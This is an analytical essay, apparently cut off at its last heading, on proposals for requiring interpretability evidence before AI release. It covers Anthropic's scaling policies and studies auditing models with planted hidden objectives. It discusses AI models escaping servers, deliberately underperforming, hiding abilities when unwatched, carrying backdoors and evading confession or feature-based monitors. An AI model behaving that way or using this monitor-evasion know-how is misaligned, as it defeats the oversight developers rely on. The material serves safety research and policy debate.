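*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, where doing so is safe, and that outside experts review the reasons for those assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The paper recommends stopping development and certain deployments if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the reasons are inadequate.

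Suppose a company wants to show that its model cannot escape from the company's servers. It gives the model a set of hacking puzzles, and the model fails them. The company can infer that the model is unable to escape only if:

- it has considered every way in which the model might escape,
- no model could escape without the skills needed for the puzzles,
- and the model was doing its best.

A model that persuaded an employee to copy its files would violate the second assumption, because it could escape without solving any puzzles. Barnett and Thiergart think companies may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, since experts can study what criminals can do. They do not see how anyone could currently justify these assumptions for models that act on their own, because a model might find methods that no human had thought of.

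They are also less confident than Hubinger that evaluators can uncover a model's full abilities. He thinks training a model on a specific task would make it hard to hide an ability. They point out that evaluators may not know every technique for bringing out abilities, and a model might underperform on purpose. If they are right, Hubinger's plan has another problem, because the understanding he requires depends on how capable the model appears to be.

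Companies also use tests on existing models to predict when future ones will become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these forecasts. One is that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does, but nobody can yet predict how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one. Barnett and Thiergart propose stopping development of high-risk systems unless reviewers think the assumptions are very likely to hold.

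The proposals therefore make quite different things a condition.

| Proposal | What the developer must show | What waits until then |
|---|---|---|
| Tutt | The algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use | Sale |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The system is lawful, fair, accurate and secure | Deployment |
| Hubinger | The developer knows what model it got and why | Not specified |
| Turner | Predicted probabilities are within the tolerance | Deployment, and possibly further training |
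| Tegmark and Omohundro | A checkable proof that the system meets its specification | Running the system |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | A guarantee that holds within a model of the world | Not specified |
| ControlAI | A valid safety justification | Deployment |
| Barnett and Thiergart | The assumptions behind the safety tests are sound | Further development and certain deployments |

### When the condition amounts to a ban

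A condition that no developer can meet works as a ban. Turner imagined a critic objecting that his test would stop anyone from training new frontier models for a long time, and his first answer was "Good." He added that the delay might become too long, which was one reason he did not lobby for the test as it stood. Barnett and Thiergart write that many of the assumptions they list cannot currently be well justified, so their rule could halt work on high-risk models now. Hubinger knew of no clear example of sufficient understanding, so a strict version of his standard could also cause a halt, though he did not ask for one.

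Legislators who want a halt could enact one directly, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use for training. Turner preferred his test to a 30-year limit of this kind because nobody knows whether 30 years is the right period, and the test would let development resume once people had learned enough. The test would also give companies a commercial reason to study their models.

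Requiring proof of understanding gives companies a reason to hire researchers only if they believe they can eventually pass. If they cannot predict how even a two-layer model will behave, they may get more from lobbying for a looser tolerance or moving abroad. A graduated standard would avoid this, but a regulator who starts with a tolerance that today's models can meet may approve models that nobody really understands. Voters would also find it harder to judge a ban written as a test than an explicit ban. Legislators should at least say whether they expect anyone to pass.

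None of these conditions would ban all AI. A lender could predict every output of a twelve-line scorecard, and a company could prove a good deal about a small program. Like Rudin's proposal, a strict test would favour systems that people can understand, but it would apply even where no readable substitute exists. It would therefore mainly restrict general-purpose models, and the losses would include the medical and scientific benefits people had hoped to get from them.

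Requiring proof of understanding also changes the worry about established companies. A large developer can afford more interpretability researchers than a start-up, which would help if passing depended mostly on the number of researchers. But its largest models would also be the hardest to understand. A strict test might therefore favour a small company with a small model, while a lenient one that accepted long safety reports would probably favour whoever could pay the most people to write them.

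### Paying for research instead

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends public funding for interpretability research rather than a mandate. It cites an industry estimate that understanding models' internals reliably could take five to ten years, while some experts expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both are right, governments would have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind other countries. The memo proposes grants, prizes and tax credits to speed up the research, and joint projects in which companies and federal agencies look for weaknesses in AI used for national security.

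The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but did not make interpretability a condition of release. Amodei also prefers disclosure to a mandate for now.

Funding research avoids having to write a test before anyone knows what it should measure, but it doesn't make any developer wait if the research takes longer than expected. It also leaves taxpayers to pay for much of the work, whereas Hubinger hoped a standard would make companies put far more effort into understanding than outside researchers could. Governments could do both by funding research now and setting a date to review whether a test has become possible.

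The Federation of American Scientists proposes one mild condition, that federal agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or a more interpretable one for $11 million. If it adds $2 million to the opaque system's price for the risk of not understanding it, the more interpretable system is cheaper. The opaque system's maker could still win with a low enough bid, and could sell the system to anyone else.

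Even this preference requires officials to judge which of two systems is more interpretable, and by how much. The memo acknowledges that such rankings are currently difficult and that standard measures of interpretability may be premature. An agency that judged wrongly would pay too much for a system, but a licensing authority that relied on the same measures could keep a safe model off the market or approve a dangerous one.

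## Developers' own goals from 2023 for interpretability before release

When governments fund interpretability research without requiring results, developers decide how well they must understand a model before releasing it. Several have written policies on when to hold a model back. Anthropic's documents have mentioned interpretability since 2023, first as a possible future requirement for release and later as a goal.

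### A gate with an unwritten condition

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological material. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1, and Claude at the time appeared to be ASL-2. ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have limited ability to act on their own.

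ASL-4 was too far off to define. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for it "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today", such as using interpretability to show from a model's mechanism that it was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. In the policy itself, Anthropic guessed that it would need enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not, of its own accord, undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

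In the policy, Anthropic also promised to test a model every time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin, so that a model just below the warning point at one test would still be short of the danger point at the next. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

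Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked the right safeguards, but it had only guessed that interpretability would be one of them. It could also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

### What the evidence might look like

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for ASL-4 models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. It imagined a developer whose model might be capable of sabotaging the company's work, hiding its abilities during tests or undermining the people and systems that oversee it. The developer would proceed roughly as follows:

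1. It extracts features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) from every layer of the model.
2. A weaker, more trusted model labels the features, and researchers pick out those related to sabotage. They class some, such as deception, as a moderate concern and others, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, as a high concern.
3. The developer monitors these features while people use the model. If a high-concern feature becomes active, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
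4. To find hidden abilities, researchers tell the model that nobody is monitoring it and adjust its internal activity so that it behaves as if it believes this. They then do the same with the statement that it is being tested. A model that performs much better when it believes nobody is watching may have been underperforming on purpose.
5. The developer never uses the features in training, because that could teach the model to avoid setting off the alarm.

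The developer would then have to show that the alarm detects misbehaviour. Its researchers would train three "model organisms", models with deliberate faults, and check that the worrying features activated every time a model misbehaved. Switching those features off should also stop the misbehaviour, which would be evidence that the features help cause it.

The developer would also need to know that it hadn't missed an important feature. The sketch suggests measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in a certain context. Suppose a backdoor takes 200 examples and the method for finding features needs 50 examples of a pattern to detect it. A random quarter of the training data would contain about 50 of the 200 examples, so a careful developer would run the method on more than a quarter. The sketch assumes that harmful aims which arise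 by accident would take at least as many examples as a planted backdoor.

Finally, a red team would build models with hidden faults, and a blue team would use the whole procedure to try to catch them. The red team would have to explain how each fault could plausibly arise in real training. As in the auditing game that Hubinger considered, success with planted faults may not carry over to real ones.

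Anthropic wrote that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and that nothing in them was a commitment or a plan. The results in the interpretability sketch were imaginary and optimistic. The feature for harmful intent might become active whenever the model wrote about a villain such as Voldemort. A model's representations might change during a long task until the alarm no longer detected harmful intent in its reasoning. The most subtle features might be too hard for a weak model to label, and the developer could not safely trust a stronger model to label them.

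The sketch is still much more specific than the 2023 policy, and an outsider with access to the model could repeat many of its tests. But it doesn't set a pass mark. If the red team fools the blue team once, and the blue team then improves its method and wins every later round, the developer could call that a success, while a sceptic could say the blue team had only learned to catch this red team's tricks.

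### Amodei's two dates

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI".

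The two dates can be consistent if detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing very advanced models reliably. Amodei did not define "most" or "reliably", and both would be hard to define. Researchers can plant ten faults in a model and count how many they find, but nobody knows how many unplanted faults a model has. Anthropic could therefore claim to have met the goal on its own set of test problems, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

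Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before the dependable scan. He called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", but he did not propose that companies wait for the scan. He predicted, without committing Anthropic to it, that tests of this kind would become a key part of how the company tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4.

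Because it was still unclear what a law should demand, he preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, to making tests compulsory. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

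His objection to a mandate is reasonable, but it also applies to Anthropic's goal. If nobody can specify what a law should require, the company will struggle to say what would count as meeting its own target. A vague target does less harm in a research plan than in a law, because Anthropic can revise the plan without breaking the law, and the plan doesn't keep competitors' products off the market. But a vague target gives the public little to hold the company to.

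### From a promise to pause to a plan

A month after the essay, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. One threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes the affirmative case that Anthropic would have to make after crossing it. The company had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement did not name interpretability, so Anthropic could have relied on other evidence, such as behavioural tests.

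On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the new version dropped the commitment to pause and the promise of an affirmative case. It also replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold. Instead, it has a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

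Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. One row covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. Anthropic's column for these models includes alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". In the industry column, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That column suggests monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people, but does not mention interpretability.

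Developers could provide that evidence with or without interpretability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, kept the same wording on interpretability. According to a footnote in both versions, the company's column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The commitment to use interpretability came mainly from the roadmap, whose goals the policy describes as "not hard commitments".

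### Whether Anthropic was right to drop the gate

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

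Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They also report another of the company's arguments, that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly measures or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it would break. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Since its second version, the policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

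The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects most to the lack of any gate before deployment. He also points out that Anthropic itself would decide whether its argument is strong, and says he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. In a companion post, he credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but says the company broke promises people had relied on.

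Mowshowitz goes slightly too far in saying that there is no gate. Under the new policy, a designated officer still approves relevant deployment decisions and judges, with the chief executive, whether each Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a model at the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so Mowshowitz's description is nearly right for a close race.

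In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clarification does not address another of his complaints, that the company had dropped its preparations for a pause. A company that has not planned its finances for a pause may find stopping too expensive, even if it wants to.

The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic gave up a unilateral pause, but not why it left interpretability out of its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations describe what all developers should do together, so a careful developer would not fall behind by following them. Anthropic says it kept them general because it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. Amodei makes a similar argument against a mandate. Developers can adapt a flexible standard as methods improve, but for now they would largely assess their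 own compliance.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

The May 2026 version of the roadmap included a goal that involved interpretability. Anthropic (2026) promised to take several steps by 1 October to keep its models in line with Claude's constitution, a public document that describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and the principles Claude should follow. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal "in its current form" and reported how it had done.

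| What Anthropic had planned | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | It had done so and would continue |
| Check its training data systematically against the constitution | It checked a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely |
| Use interpretability findings in alignment assessments | Interpretability had become an important part of the method, with evidence in all recent system cards |
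| Test its methods on intentionally misaligned models | It tested its alignment arguments this way and published the findings, but less extensively than it had intended |

By Anthropic's account, the work on interpretability succeeded, but the tests on misaligned models fell short. Such tests, which use models with deliberately planted faults, are one of the few ways to find out whether an interpretability method detects what it should. Anthropic could therefore include interpretability evidence in every system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, without knowing how often its methods missed a problem.

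The training-data check is hard to interpret. When Anthropic repeated it on another sample, it again flagged nothing. The company's usual reviews may already catch every serious problem, or both processes may miss the same ones. Deliberately adding some bad examples to the data would help distinguish these possibilities.

Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals were most effective for alignment, and promised to publish more. It had earlier committed to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them. It described most of the work as done, so its account doesn't show that it broke this commitment. But it did not replace the goal, even with a more modest one for the tests that had fallen short.

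On the same day, Anthropic reported completing another goal early. It had wanted an internal system that was better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the goal named a group that the system had to outperform, so it could have failed. The alignment goal required only that assessments "incorporate findings" from interpretability, which a single minor finding would satisfy.

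None of the roadmap's remaining goals concerns interpretability. The new policy goals include a proposal to give independent evaluators deeper access. In the roadmap, Anthropic neither renews nor withdraws Amodei's target for 2027. It still expects to have achieved consistent alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027. This leaves little time to replace the retired goal before the company may need the audits most.

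### What other developers require

Other companies also have policies on when to hold a model back. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three developers. All three had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient for the risk. Interpretability is only one possible source of evidence on whether safeguards are sufficient.

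Developers' approval procedures also leave room for judgement. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* describes the procedures as of 2025. When a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. These rules establish who decides. A committee could refuse to approve a model until it saw interpretability evidence, but that would be its own judgement rather than a fixed requirement.

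In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI could follow the EU's code without examining a model's internals.

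The developers' statements fall into different categories, depending on whether they can stop a release.

| Statement | Kind | Does it name interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise of 2023 to pause without adequate safeguards | Gate | Only in a guess about ASL-4 |
| Anthropic's safety-case sketch of 2024 | Research proposal | Yes |
| Amodei's target for 2027 | Goal | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | Disclosure duty | Yes |
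| Anthropic's affirmative case, dropped in 2026 | Gate | No |
| Anthropic's plan for automated research, 2026 | Goal | Yes |
| Anthropic's roadmap goal, retired in October 2026 | Goal | Yes |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Disclosure | No |
| Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead | Conditional gate | No |
| Approval procedures at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 | Gate | Not in the rules on who approves |

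Anthropic's conditional promise could still make interpretability necessary in practice. If the company were clearly ahead and its newest model recognised most tests, evidence from inside the model might be the only way to argue strongly that it had no dangerous goals, because good behaviour in the tests would prove little. Anthropic would then have to produce that evidence or wait, although its policy contains no such requirement. It could also decide, on its own judgement, that monitoring and internal restrictions were enough or that it had lost its lead.

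## Tests from 2025 of whether looking inside a model finds hidden faults

In setting its target for 2027, Anthropic assumes that interpretability can find most of a model's faults. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and counting how often an auditor finds them with and without tools for examining the model's internals. The tools sometimes help, but auditors have often found more with clever prompting.

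### What each tool reports

When a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and wants to use its activations to find out whether it ever deceives users on purpose.

The cheapest tool is a probe, a small classifier that the developer trains on activations from, say, 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers. It computes

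score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer then gets a deception score for every new answer. But a probe can only find the kind of thing it has examples of, so it may miss a new form of deception. It may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as fiction. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

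A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a fixed pattern and each *f* is its current strength. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. The developer gets a short list of active features for each word. A person or another model has labelled each feature after seeing which texts activate it. She might notice a feature for concealment without looking for it. She will miss a fault if it lies in the part of *h* that the sum does not reproduce, or if its feature has a misleading label. Barez and colleagues list other failures, including duplicated features and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

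Circuit tracing is meant to show how features inside a model influenced one another and the answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable approximations and draw a graph of these influences. Anthropic used this method to find the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59. Each graph covers a single prompt and describes the approximation, so researchers still have to check it by intervening on the real model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, so a developer who relied on circuit tracing alone would often have no good account of how the model reached its answer.

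Other methods put internal states into words. The "logit lens" lists the words a model would be most likely to output if it stopped at a middle layer, and the "Jacobian lens" corrects this method to work better in early layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the assistant hiding something?", but its answers can be fluent and wrong.

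Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This checks the description, because the second model should do badly if something important is missing. The method showed, for instance, that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" before reaching the word. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every detail in the description is true.

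Researchers can also change the activations. In steering, they add a pattern, such as one associated with honesty, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### The auditing game of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then had four teams look for the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams succeeded.

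Teams in the auditing game identified the model's hidden objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active. But the game also included methods that don't require access to the model's internals, such as making the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may reveal it when writing as someone else. The teams' success therefore shows that an audit can work, but not how much interpretability contributed.

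The test was also small, with four teams and one model. If the teams count as independent attempts, three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. In another game that year, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

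Human auditors cannot repeat a test, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. They started from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their behaviour. Half learned only by imitating evasive answers, while the training for the other half also penalised confessions.

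The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, usually using one extra tool, and then named ten behaviours the model might be hiding. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus letting the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
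| Chat, plus letting the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The methods in the middle three rows used a helper model that wrote and ran many varied prompts. Without the helper, these methods were no better than ordinary chat.

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and imitated evasive answers. On the models whose training had penalised confessions, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These models probably resemble a skilled deceiver most closely, so they are the ones on which a developer would most need the tools to work.

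A tool can mislead the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator wasted its time on them.

Internal tools helped more with some models than the averages suggest. Using only chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it noticed active features about AI governance, asked about them and found the bias in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, although two of the prompting methods reached 15. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator could have that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in almost every run.

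The investigator caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE produced a feature about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have used the clue. Developers who want to use interpretability in a release test therefore have to test the whole procedure, including whoever reads the output.

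### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

Prompting did well in AuditBench partly because the models' responses revealed some information about their hidden faults. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model's explanations are no help. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten facts. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight was low and logging was off.

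A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third did not learn to give explanations, and a third learned to cite facts that had not affected the decision. Another language model acted as the auditor. It saw ten of a model's decisions and at most one other source of information, then predicted 90 more of that model's decisions.

| Further information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
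|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, added about four or five percentage points when the model did not explain itself truthfully. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens made no reliable difference.

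Zhong and colleagues investigated why. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores but only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended far more on which fact it was (47%). Many tools detected the topic of the model's input rather than the basis for its decision. An auditor might therefore find a strong signal for "oversight" in a model whose decisions don't depend on oversight at all.

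The researchers also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

*I* is the information, in natural-log units, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer when the auditor already has the example decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. If *I* is 0.005, even a perfect auditor gains at most five percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. A developer who claims interpretability found a fault should therefore say whether prompting would have found it too.

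The tested model was tiny by current standards and followed neat rules about ten labelled facts, which real models do not. Zhong and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes their negative results more worrying, since tools that fail in an easy setting are unlikely to do better in a hard one. That is reasonable for the task they set, but a tool that predicts yes-or-no decisions poorly might still be good at detecting when a model suspects it is being tested.

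SAEs had also done poorly in an earlier test. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes recognised harmful requests better than probes built on SAE features, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

### The recipe for planting a fault

A detection rate means little if it depends on how researchers planted the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless quirks in models in different ways. The quirks were stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever someone mentioned the military. Within each group, the researchers adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often.

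An activation oracle's success rate at revealing the quirk still varied greatly. It averaged 41.1% in models that had learned the quirk directly, but fell to 16.3% in new "student" models trained on those models' outputs. For students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it was 5.6%.

In a more realistic test, the researchers altered part of the data that the model's original developers had used in a late stage of training, so that the quirk arose along with the model's ordinary habits. The oracle succeeded in 10.8% of cases. Real faults presumably arise during ordinary training, so this figure may be a better guide than 41.1% to how often the oracle would find them, although the models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless.

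Most of the better results also required comparing the altered model with the original. A developer who plants a quirk has the original, but a frontier model has no fault-free version to compare it with.

How well these tools work also depends on the type of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent recover biases about race, but steering lowered its recovery rate for biases about age by 0.21. When the agent used prompting alone, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words.

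A company could report a high detection rate because it happened to plant faults that its tools find easily. The result would be more convincing if the company planted faults in several ways and reported the worst detection rate as well as the average.

### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from ordinary use instead of planting faults, then changed the prompts to find the cause. One model, Gemma 3, misread a short piece of code that produced random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of results as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

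The researchers turned many such experiments into questions about whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the change had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had moved it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions, first from the conversation alone and then with an internal tool. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs did not improve its answers. Two other companies' models did no better with the tools, and an overnight automated search found no better ways to use them.

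Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and some helped develop these tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

They also suggest why the tools do better on planted faults. Suppose researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret. If an auditor asks it about the weather and finds "moon" active inside, the word stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. In the case of the misread code, the cause was the word "max", which was already in the prompt. A tool that reports "max" is active therefore adds nothing, because the auditor needs to know that the word caused the mistake. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

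Karvonen and colleagues agree that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions, since anyone can change the prompt and see what happens. They use the questions as a stand-in for cases where no such check exists, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested made a model behave well. Failure on the stand-in is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that a tool would fail in those cases. The researchers also did not let the tools intervene on the model, because this would have come close to running the experiment itself, though a release test could allow interventions.

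Supporters often say the tools are valuable because they suggest hypotheses that people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of strange behaviour. In one, a model answered English questions in Russian because of badly translated training data. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

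These experiments might underrate interpretability because companies work far harder to make a commercial chatbot say the right things than researchers do with a test model. Prompting may therefore reveal less about a commercial model, and examining its internals may be comparatively more informative. Nobody can test this without knowing what faults commercial models have.

### One layer among several

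Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in AI systems much more capable than people. He was responding to a view he used to hold, that only interpretability can show whether a model is deceptive. On that view, a deceptive model can produce whatever answers its developers want, but its internal computation would be much harder to fake.

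Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are weak but thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also introduce errors, and researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed one. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that either approach will reach that level without a breakthrough. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

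He would still use interpretability, alongside other imperfect methods, because one method may find a fault that another misses. He thinks reading a model's written reasoning is probably an easier place to start. That method may be becoming less effective, since OpenAI has reported that written reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and that nobody can fully establish this without interpretability. They also acknowledge that the field has had little practical effect. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it helps anyone make a decision, and many never compare it with simple alternatives such as prompting. In their survey, Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for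 the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

These positions are compatible, because internal evidence could be necessary for a convincing case that a model is safe and still be far from sufficient. That supports requiring developers to look inside a model and report what they find, but not treating a clean result as enough to approve its release.

### What system cards do with internal evidence

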